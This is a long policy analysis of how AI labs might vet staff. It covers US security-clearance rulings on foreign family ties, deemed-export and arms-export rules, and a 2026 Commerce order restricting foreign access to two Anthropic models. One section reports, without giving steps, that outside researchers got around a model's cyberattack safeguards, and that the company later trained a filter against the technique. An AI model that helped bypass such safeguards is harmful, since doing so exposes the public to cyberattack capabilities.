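The engineer lost his case. Foreman (2024), in *ISCR Case No. 23-01782*, ruled in favor of a 73-year-old man who had fled mainland China for Hong Kong as a child or young man, emigrated to the United States, and run a restaurant before working for a defense contractor.

| Fact | Engineer, denied in 2026 | Former restaurant owner, granted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
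| Relatives abroad | Both parents, in mainland China | Five step-siblings, in Hong Kong |
| Their jobs | Retired; mother a hospital clerk, father a government clerk | Not discussed |
| Contact | Once or twice a week | Three to five times a week |
| Visits | 2018, 2019, 2023 and 2024 | None for over 17 years |
| Property abroad | None, but expects to inherit a flat worth $100,000 to $150,000 | None mentioned |
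| In the United States since | 2006 | 1971 |
| US citizen since | 2022 | 1977 |
| Children | Three, all US citizens | Two, both born in the US |

The concern was that Chinese officials might put pressure on the engineer through his parents, for example by stopping a pension if they had one. Nobody alleged that he would choose to help China. His employer rated him among its best staff, and Harvey called his American ties strong. His parents were obscure retirees, but this did not help his case because the Appeal Board has held that obscurity is a poor guide to risk. The government had also listed the engineer's parents-in-law as residents of China, but by the time of the hearing they were living in the family's home in the United States, and Harvey dismissed the concern about them.

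The older man was in touch with his relatives more often than the engineer was, so frequency of contact can't explain the different results. Foreman relied on the man's deep ties to the United States. The man had lived there for 53 years and held a clearance for ten of them, and ties to step-siblings are usually weaker than ties to parents. The case was also easy by the end, since the government's lawyer agreed to a short decision in the man's favor.

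The Appeal Board of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals no longer treats ties to Hong Kong as much safer than ties to mainland China. *ISCR Case No. 24-00750* (2025) concerned a 30-year-old US citizen who had served eight years in the reserves. His parents lived in Hong Kong, and he part-owned a home there worth about $350,000. The judge granted his clearance after warning the government's lawyer not to "count on [him] writing a whole lot about China". The board reversed the decision, partly because the judge had not written much about China.

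Adjudicators have cleared people with relatives in mainland China. *ISCR Case No. 14-00021* (Mendez, 2014) cleared a man with in-laws there. He had lived in the United States for nearly 30 years and worked as a federal contractor for over 20. *ISCR Case No. 04-06564* (Henry, 2005) cleared a man whose wife kept in regular contact with her father and sister in China, though he had no real contact with them.

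In February 2026, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' appeal board reversed a decision to grant clearance to a man in a similar position (*ISCR Case No. 24-02470*, 2026). The board presumed that he shared his wife's affection for her parents, although he could barely talk to them because he spoke no Chinese and they spoke no English. To protect his job, his wife had cut her video calls with them from every week or two to about once a month, but the board gave this little weight because her feelings for them had not changed. The decision is hard on the couple, but its logic is difficult to fault, since any applicant could otherwise qualify by temporarily reducing contact with relatives.

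These rulings are too few to show whether the system has become stricter. Judges were already denying clearances in such cases in 2018, including to a man who had been a US citizen for 20 years and visited his father and sisters in China almost every year (Department of Defense, 2018). The board has held since at least 2002 that applicants with relatives in a hostile country carry a "very heavy burden".

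### Taiwan and Spain

Taiwan is friendly to the United States, but two applicants with parents there got opposite results. One was a linguist who grew up there, came to the United States in 2015 and became a citizen in 2020. She sent her destitute father $680 a month and described their relationship as toxic. Foreman granted her clearance, giving weight to her American husband, her children and the couple's three US properties.

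The other applicant was American by birth. His family took him to Taiwan as a toddler, and he returned to the United States for college in 2018. He was single and in his mid-twenties, called his mother weekly and had about $300 in a Taiwanese bank. In 2023 he went back to Taiwan for four months of compulsory military service. A judge granted him a clearance, but the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' Appeal Board reversed the decision in *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026). The board criticized the judge for saying too little about Taiwan's position and the threat from China.

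These results are the opposite of what birthplace alone would have produced. The linguist won because she had a family and property in the United States and felt close to no one in Taiwan. The test therefore favors people old enough to have married and bought houses. A 25-year-old has had little time to form "longstanding" ties, and frontier labs hire many people around that age.

Spain is the friendliest country in these rulings. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, Hale (2026) granted a clearance to a Spanish-born professor at a leading American technology university. His parents live in Spain, and he sees them about twice a year. He had advised a Spanish ministry's research institute and companies with Spanish state funding, and had founded two American companies with Chinese former students. He resigned from two Spanish advisory boards the day before the case record closed.

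Unlike the engineer with parents in China, the professor had worked with a foreign government. The US government's lawyer offered evidence about China because of the former students, but none about Spain.

### How much the country decides

Adjudicators give much more weight to an applicant's relatives who live in a hostile state, even if those relatives have no connection to its government. In the Hong Kong case, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals named Russia, Iran, North Korea and China as hostile, and said that any country whose policies consistently threaten US security may also qualify.

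The country where an employee's relatives live matters because the Chinese government has pressured people by threatening their relatives, and there is no comparable record for Spain. A lab that ignored the country would treat an employee whose mother lives in Chengdu as facing the same pressure as one whose mother lives in Madrid.

The problem is that the country where an applicant's relatives live leaves little room for other evidence. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00963* (2026), the board upheld a denial for a Russian-born engineer who left in 2016 because he disliked the country's politics and had not been back. He had four children living and attending school in the United States, and spoke to his elderly mother one to three times a month. In these 2025 and 2026 rulings, no applicant with a parent or parent-in-law in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia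 ended up with a clearance. The sample is small and skewed toward hard cases, since officials approve the easy ones without a hearing. Still, most adults who emigrate from China leave their parents behind and keep calling them. For them, a test of family ties can come close to a test of national origin, even though it would treat an American-born colleague with in-laws in Shanghai the same way.

Adjudicators must also resolve any doubt in favor of national security, and once they have a concern, they apply a strong presumption against the applicant. A government with plenty of other candidates may be able to reject people on this basis, but a lab that followed the same rules would lose many of the researchers it competes hardest to hire.

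An applicant who thinks the result is unfair can do little about it in court. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that reviews federal dismissals could not second-guess the denial. The justices wrote that no one has a "right" to a clearance and that such decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". They also cited having close relatives in a hostile country as a valid reason for denial unrelated to a person's conduct.

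Courts can still check whether an agency followed its own procedures, and they may hear some constitutional claims. But lower courts have relied on *Egan* to reject most job discrimination claims that would require them to review the reasons for a denial. This makes the ban on national-origin discrimination hard to enforce. SEAD 4 also creates no right to judicial review.

### Whether the judgments predict betrayal

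In *Egan*, the justices called clearance decisions "an inexact science at best". Their accuracy is hard to measure because the government learns that it cleared a spy only if it catches one. It can't learn whether the people it turned down would have betrayed secrets, because they were never given any, so nobody will know if Harvey was wrong about the engineer.

Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Victor Manuel Rocha all held clearances while they spied, so adjudicators miss some people, but the known cases don't show how often. Guideline B may be part of the reason Herbig found so little coercion among American spies. Another possible reason is that foreign states rarely try coercion, in which case many of the denials under Guideline B prevented no harm.

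Some evidence suggests that adjudicators weigh foreign ties inconsistently, so two people with the same family could get different decisions. In the cases of the young man from Taiwan, the reservist from Hong Kong and the husband with Chinese in-laws, a judge and the Appeal Board reached opposite decisions on the same file. ClearanceJobs, a trade publication, describes a woman whom a judge considered a perfect candidate "except her family connections to a dictator". She did not get a Top Secret clearance, though she had already obtained a Secret one under the same guidelines. Part of this disagreement is about how heavy the burden of proof should be, not about what the person will do.

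The government now relies less on a single prediction. It once reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. Under continuous vetting, automated systems now check criminal, financial, travel and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by October 2021.

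This should catch an arrest or a sudden debt much sooner. It is much less likely to catch foreign pressure, because no American database will record that two officers visited someone's parents in Chengdu. It also did not stop Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who posted classified documents online for months before his arrest in April 2023. The useful warning in his case came from his supervisors, who had caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need, but the Air Force's inspector general found that some of them had deliberately failed to report all they knew.

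### What a private lab would have to do without

A lab could borrow Guideline B's questions, as some people have proposed, but would have far less power to check the answers. Lying on the government's questionnaire is a federal crime, and applicants sign releases that open their records to investigators. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence also lists directives on polygraphs, reporting duties and the use of social media in vetting. A lab can make reporting foreign contacts a condition of employment and can fire someone for lying, but it can't send agents with government authority to question an employee's former neighbors. Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff, though this matters little, since Ames passed his.

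A lab's lack of access to intelligence files matters more. Guideline B lets adjudicators use classified counterintelligence information, such as a report that a foreign service has taken an interest in the applicant. That is almost the most important thing for a lab to know. A lab can't learn it from a questionnaire, because the applicant may not know it herself, so the lab would depend on the FBI to tell it.

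A lab also has no one like the judges. They are Defense Department employees, so their independence is limited, but they sometimes overrule the officials who objected to an applicant, and they have to give reasons that she can appeal. According to an investigator's notes, the young man from Taiwan had said that his parents created a conflict of interest for him. At his hearing he denied saying it and testified that the opinion was the investigator's. He lost, but he had a lawyer and could contest the notes in front of someone who hadn't written them. At a lab, the person who interviews an employee about her parents may also decide whether she keeps her access.

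## Export licensing: nationality under one rule, personal contacts under another

An engineer on a work visa normally can't get a security clearance, but her employer may need an export license before she can do her job. Showing her certain technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department controls commercial technology with possible military uses through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the State Department controls military technology through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Both departments sort people by nationality, though since 2011 the State Department has let some foreign companies examine an employee's travel and contacts instead.

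### What counts as an export inside the United States

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it. Lawyers call this a deemed export. US citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons, so the rule doesn't cover releases to them.

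According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), a release can occur without an employee receiving a file, such as when they inspect equipment that reveals controlled technology or talk to a colleague about it. Reading source code can also count as a release, but running the compiled program does not. Published information and research intended for publication are exempt.

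BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* justifies the rule by arguing that nothing passes on technical know-how more effectively than working side by side. It also says that the EAR does not regulate hiring. A company may hire anyone with permission to work, then seek a license for what it wants to show them. Companies that use export rules as a reason not to hire foreigners have paid penalties for discrimination.

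Releasing technology to a foreign person counts as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and the company needs a license only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. An Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain counts as British for as long as he keeps that status. If a person's status is unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country the person is more closely tied to. These ties best reveal exposure to foreign legal compulsion, but BIS considers them only when status is unclear.

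A person's employment can also affect whether a company needs a license to show him technology. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that companies generally need a license to supply. An engineer who used to work for a listed Indian organization is treated like any other Indian citizen, but if he is only on sabbatical from it, showing him technology counts as giving it to the organization.

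### A Chinese citizen with Canadian residency joins a chip team

Suppose a Chinese citizen with Canadian permanent residency joins a chip-design team in San Jose on a work visa. Her Canadian permanent residency is more recent than her Chinese citizenship, so anything the team shows her counts as an export to Canada.

Her team is working on gate-all-around transistors, a recent design in which the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides. eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, as it stood in June 2026, requires a license to export this technology anywhere in the world. But it exempts deemed exports unless the person's most recent citizenship or residency is in one of two groups of restricted countries. China is in both groups and Canada is in neither, so she can start work on Monday without a license.

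According to a flowchart by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024), if the company hired a colleague with the same degree and only a Chinese passport after September 6, 2024, it must seek a license for him. If he was already on the staff that day, a general license covers him, and the company has to file reports.

Canada generally expects permanent residents to spend at least two years out of every five there, so the Canadian resident could lose her status, and the advantage it gives her, by settling in California. If she lost it, her work would count as an export to China, even if her family, property and travel in China had not changed.

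If the team used only technology covered by the US controls on advanced AI chips, neither engineer would need a license under those controls, because BIS exempted deemed exports from them in October 2022. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China's Military-Civilian* (2024) reports that BIS officials made the exemption because they had concluded that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would take the technology home. Most companies that commented on the exemption supported it, warning that licensing would force them to remove experienced staff.

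The inspector general did not dispute that choice but objected that BIS relied on companies' internal controls and had no program to check whether they worked. Google's controls missed a year of Linwei Ding's uploads, which makes that criticism hard to rebut.

### What goes into a license application

Each application covers one named person. The company submits her passport, visa and work authorization, a resume, and a letter explaining what she will see and why she needs it. The resume must list her place of birth, every citizenship and foreign permanent residency she holds, and her education, jobs, publications and military service, and it must explain any gaps. The company should also list any family or property she has in the United States. Licensing officers use this information to judge whether the technology might reach someone who shouldn't have it.

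The deemed-export rule involves some individual judgment. Nationality determines whether the government examines a person, and that person's history helps determine the result. BIS's policy is to approve an application if it finds no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions.

Officials from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review applications, and BIS can draw on intelligence reports, though it seems to do so for few applications. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* says the unit that collects such information supplied it for 629 applications, fewer than 2 percent of the total. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the other departments lacked ready access to all the information BIS held. Their officials also said BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting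 them.

A license usually comes with three standard conditions. The engineer must certify in writing that she understands the terms and won't pass on the technology without getting any further license she needs. The company must have procedures to keep her within the limits of the license. It must also report once a year whether her job or immigration status has changed. The license is valid only while her visa and work permit are, and she no longer needs it once she gets a green card, although the green card doesn't change who could put pressure on her parents.

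### How long a license takes

According to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, BIS handled roughly 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025 and took an average of 62 days to process each one. The average was 60 days in 2024. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days each. It approved 85 percent of them, returned 13 percent without a decision and denied 2 percent.

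In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), BIS's critics blamed its current leadership for the slowdown and for losing staff. They compared 2025 with 2023, but almost all of the increase in average processing time had happened by 2024. Their stronger complaint was about applications that BIS was reportedly holding indefinitely despite a 90-day legal limit, which the average leaves out because it covers only processed applications. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, exporters reported waits much longer than the official 2023 average, though the sample leaned toward semiconductor companies. GAO found that the BIS division that handles licensing had 218 funded positions in 2024, one more than in 2013.

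None of these figures separates licenses for people from licenses for goods, so a lab can't tell how long an engineer would have to wait. The best breakdown is from fiscal 2002, when BIS approved 777 licenses for China. Of those, 40 percent were for deemed exports, or about 310 people if each license covered one person. In June 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks (2026) proposed an amendment that would make BIS report the processing time for deemed exports separately.

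### The parts of a technology control plan

The company has to submit a technology control plan with its application. This is a firm's written rules on who may reach controlled technology and under what safeguards. BIS looks for six parts:

- a commitment from management to follow export rules
- physical security, such as locked rooms and badges
- information security, such as limits on who can open which files
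- procedures for screening staff
- training
- regular checks by the company that the plan is working

Just Security recommends that every frontier lab with foreign staff who might encounter controlled information adopt such a plan, but the lab would also have to log staff prompts to internal AI models and the models' outputs. A chipmaker can log who opens a stored file, but an internal AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, for example during a test of whether it can help design a weapon.

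Most of these measures would be useful against any insider. But BIS asks the plan to prevent unauthorized release to foreign persons, so a company could meet that standard and still let its US citizen employees open everything. Ahmad Abouammo, the US citizen convicted in the Twitter case, would not have counted as a foreign person.

### The short life of the weights control

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) added model weights to the agency's control list for the first time, under classification number 4E091. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. A company would have needed a license to send such weights to any country. BIS would normally have approved exports to a group of close allies and refused the rest.

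Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt. Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The control would therefore have loosened as open models improved.

For a lab's own staff, the most important provision was the exemption for deemed exports, which applied to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or an allied country, whatever their nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American lab could have worked with the weights in San Francisco without a license. Taking them to Shanghai on a laptop would have been an ordinary export, for which BIS would almost certainly have refused a license. Even the strictest general rule BIS has written for weights would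 have restricted where the weights went and let labs decide which of their employees could access them.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it and planned to withdraw it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The weights control stayed in the published regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule mainly about Chinese companies renting chips in overseas data centers. Older restrictions on the chips themselves stayed in force throughout, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

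No general export rule now lists model weights. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer, and it restricted Anthropic this way for about two weeks in June 2026. A lab can also need a license because of what a model produces. If an employee gets a model to generate controlled technology, the lab may have exported that technology to her, whether or not the weights are export-controlled.

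### Under arms rules, an old passport still counts

The State Department's ITAR counts more countries than the Commerce Department's EAR. Under the ITAR, releasing technical data about a weapon to a foreign person is an export to every country where she has ever held citizenship or is a permanent resident. Boston College's *Key Definitions* gives both tests. The engineer from the chip team counts as Canadian under the EAR and as both Chinese and Canadian under the ITAR. Becoming a Canadian citizen and giving up her Chinese citizenship wouldn't change either result.

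The State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licenses for Chinese nationals, so there is little point in applying for one. Few people at an AI lab work on weapons, but Just Security warns that a lab can't always know in advance whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. It suggests keeping the affected employees out of tests designed to produce weapons information, without barring them from the models altogether. That seems sensible, since the tests are a small part of a lab's work.

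### How allies' discrimination laws produced a contacts test

The ITAR also restricts what foreign companies do with American military technology after they receive it. Before 2011, a Canadian manufacturer with a license might need further approval before an employee with a second nationality could see the technology. To comply, the manufacturer had to ask staff about their citizenship and often their birthplace.

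Canadian and Australian discrimination laws limit when employers can treat staff differently because of their nationality or birthplace. In Quebec, Bell Helicopter turned away a Canadian trainee because he was born in Haiti, which was under American arms restrictions, and later settled his complaint. In Australia, Boeing's local subsidiary and other defense companies asked state tribunals for exemptions from discrimination law so that they could follow American arms export rules.

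The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) added an exemption, section 126.18, which took effect that August. The great majority of the 32 parties that commented on the proposal were unhappy with the existing policy, citing conflicts with foreign human rights laws and the cost of compliance.

The current text is in eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*. A foreign company, government or international organization that already has permission to hold unclassified American military technology can share it with regular employees of other nationalities, without asking the State Department again. It must have effective procedures to stop the technology from being diverted. It can meet this condition by requiring a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must have employees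 sign a nondisclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with countries under American arms restrictions. These contacts include:

- regular travel to such a country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- "continued demonstrated allegiance" to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a home there
- a salary or other regular payments from it
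- other acts that suggest a risk of diversion

According to the text, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from one of the most restricted countries, such as China, the company must presume that she poses a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to American officials on request.

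The State Department still prefers to sort people by nationality. A separate exemption covers employees who are nationals only of NATO or European Union member countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. A company can use the contacts test only if its own country's laws prevent it from using that exemption.

Section 126.18 applies only to recipients abroad, so a US lab can't use it to show technical data to a Chinese citizen in California, however few contacts she has in China. The lab can still use the section as a model for screening people.

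### Parents who call every week

Read literally, the test requires a company to presume that an engineer who phones her mother in Chengdu is a risk, because she has continuing contact with a Chinese national. The State Department rejected that reading when it issued the rule. It wrote that it did not intend to deny access solely because of family contacts that posed no risk of diversion, and that travel would not automatically disqualify anyone. Contact with government officials would get closer scrutiny, even if the official was a relative.

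This is a better test than the one US clearance judges apply, because it distinguishes a retired mother from an uncle in state security. But that distinction appears only in the department's explanation, not in the rule, so a cautious compliance officer may ignore it. The department also agreed that citizens of the company's own country who had given up an earlier citizenship would not need screening. That would exempt someone like the American engineer who lost his clearance case over his parents in China.

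One commenter wanted to keep the nationality test and cited Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, three engineers convicted of passing American military technology to China. The department replied that all three were naturalized US citizens, so the proposed rule would not have affected their cases, and added that they would have failed the contacts test. The point about citizenship is strong, but the claim about contacts relies on hindsight. An employer screening the men would have depended largely on what they chose to disclose, and a spy has good reason to hide the relevant contacts.

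### Whom each test stops and whom it misses

The table shows how the rules would treat five people working in the United States. The last column applies if a lab has adopted the contacts test for its own decisions.

| Person | Counted under the EAR as | Counted under the ITAR as | Contacts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, with no family, property or travel in China | Chinese | Chinese | Probably passes |
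| Chinese citizen with Canadian residency who visits her parents in Shanghai every year | Canadian | Chinese and Canadian | Flagged |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa who gave up Chinese citizenship and has no ties there | Canadian | Chinese and Canadian | Probably passes |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card and a home in Chengdu | Not covered | Not covered | Flagged |
| American-born engineer with a regular salary from a Shenzhen company | Not covered | Not covered | Flagged |

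The Commerce Department's test is easy to apply, since a company only has to check a person's passport and residence card. Getting a license for each person who needs one then takes months. The test burdens the first person in the table and misses the last two. It would also have missed Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, because he had a green card.

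The ITAR test is just as simple and much harsher. It flags the second person, whom the EAR misses, but it also flags the third. A citizenship that someone gave up 30 years ago is weak evidence of who could pressure her today. A government might reasonably accept that unfairness for weapons data, where a single leak could get people killed and few jobs require access. A lab that applied the test to ordinary model research would lose far more people.

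The contacts test does best in the table, but it takes the most work to run. A company has to question staff about their private lives, judge the answers, keep them up to date and protect a file that would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The test also relies on staff answering honestly, and Ding lied when Google asked him about outside jobs.

Section 126.18 also leaves a gap because it covers only contacts with countries under these arms restrictions. Saudi Arabia is not one of them, so a lab that copied the section word for word would not have screened Alfozan for his Saudi contacts. Asking everyone about travel, property and payments in any foreign country would close the gap, but the lab would then have to decide how much weight to give a flat in Riyadh compared with one in Chengdu or Madrid.

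## Barring people by nationality: the 2026 order to Anthropic and the national laboratories

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own engineers as well as its customers. It applied equally to a Danish engineer in San Francisco and a Chinese one in Shenzhen, regardless of their families, property or travel. Congress had already imposed a narrower bar at the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, and some senators want to extend it to every national laboratory.

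### From the release to the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and blocked most requests that could help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it to defend their systems.

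Amazon researchers soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The next day, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A White House official said the officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate, but a person close to Anthropic said the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

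The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic must apply for a license before exporting the models, including through a deemed export, to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Newstimes, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

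Officials instead gave their reasons to the press, saying in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos through Fable. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine abilities. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. This claim is specific enough for outsiders to check, but it comes from the company whose product was at stake.

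Neither account involves an employee stealing anything. If the safeguards were too weak, an American hacker could exploit them as easily as a foreign one, so a rule about nationality was poorly suited to the problem. Officials probably used it because export law, which works by restricting foreigners, let them act within hours.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that evening. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and nationality can't be determined from a customer's email address or credit card. Anthropic would also have needed to know its users' immigration status, since green card holders were exempt.

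Sorting the staff by nationality would have been much easier, because American employers must check each new employee's right to work. Just Security reports that the company's foreign-person employees also lost access. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. Nobody has published how many employees the order affected or what work it interrupted.

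Other labs worried they would be next. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a report in The Information about a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff that weekend. Kwon said OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

According to Just Security, The Information reported that before the letter to Anthropic, administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether. The industry objected, and the president's June 2 executive order on AI did not include the idea. Ten days later, the letter imposed much the same restriction at one company.

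### The talks and the terms

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and the talks continued for two weeks. On June 26, Lutnick removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted for everyone, so Anthropic's foreign employees could now legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the safer version of the same model.

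Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. DW, relaying Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

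Anthropic's published commitments do not mention vetting employees or checking nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what the company had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Officials gave Anthropic's foreign engineers back the less restricted model first, with no announced change to how the company screens them, which suggests that officials were not worried about those engineers.

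The government can issue such an order again. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

### "Is informed" letters, and whether using a model is an export

BIS usually restricts exports through public rules. It can also privately inform one company that a particular transaction now needs a license, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

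The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet required a license for every foreign person. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Kessler told the committee that the letter did not need approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, though they can approve license applications that BIS reviews.

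Lawyers disagree about whether the department had this power. The deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and Fable's customers receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, because BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now.

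The government's best reply is that access to a model makes distillation possible, which may transfer much of what the model can do. But with a lot of effort, engineers can also reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished program, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs.

These arguments would protect customers much better than engineers. Harvard Law Review concedes that giving someone the weights themselves probably is a release of technology. A court could therefore rule that Commerce had no authority over people who chat with Fable, but still let it require licenses for the foreign staff who train and store the model. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted it a week later.

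### The bar at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons while others study subjects such as particle physics and batteries. Since April 15, 2025, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have needed a waiver to enter non-public areas at the weapons sites. Ambrose (2024) lists the affected laboratories as Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The current text of this restriction is in the U.S. Code under *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*.

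The secretary of energy can waive the bar for an individual, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days beforehand that the visit serves national security and that the visitor will see no classified data. The waiver also requires a background check that found no previously unreported tie to a hostile military or intelligence service. The bar does not apply to US green card holders.

The other laboratories vet people individually, and vetting has slowed. Young (2025), in *Updated DOE Requirements for Jefferson Lab Access by Certain Foreign Nationals*, told colleagues at a physics laboratory in Virginia that vetting for people from China, Russia and several other countries would now take 45 days, up from seven. At Berkeley Lab, new employees from countries on the Department of Energy's sensitive list can no longer start work until the department approves their appointments. The department's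 March 2026 order, *DOE O 142.3C* (Department of Energy, 2026), sets out how to assess the counterintelligence risk a visitor poses, after applying any outright bar.

### The GATE Act

Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee want to exclude citizens of the same four countries and Cuba from all 17 national laboratories. Their bill, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, or GATE Act (U.S. Congress, 2025), covers a laboratory's information and technology as well as its premises, so it would also block remote access. People who already have access would lose it.

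On June 23, 2026, while the Anthropic order was still in force, the two senators wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. Their letter (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026) cites the department's figures for fiscal 2025. Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits, held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and filled about 2,100 jobs. They also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

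These figures are counts of people and visits, and the letter does not identify anyone who stole anything. The senators argue that mere presence is dangerous because China's National Intelligence Law, they say, obliges every Chinese citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services "regardless of where they reside". But their bill exempts green card holders, even though a Chinese citizen with a green card has the same duty under Chinese law as one on a work visa. If many of the 2,100 employees have green cards, the bill would leave much of the senators' concern unaddressed.

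| | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Weapons laboratories, since 2025 | GATE Act, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is barred | Every foreign person, worldwide | Citizens and agents of four countries | Citizens of five countries |
| US green card holders | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Exceptions | License from Commerce | Waiver, with 30 days' notice to Congress | Waiver if benefits outweigh risks; Congress told within 30 days |
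| Status | Lifted after 18 days | In force | Not passed |

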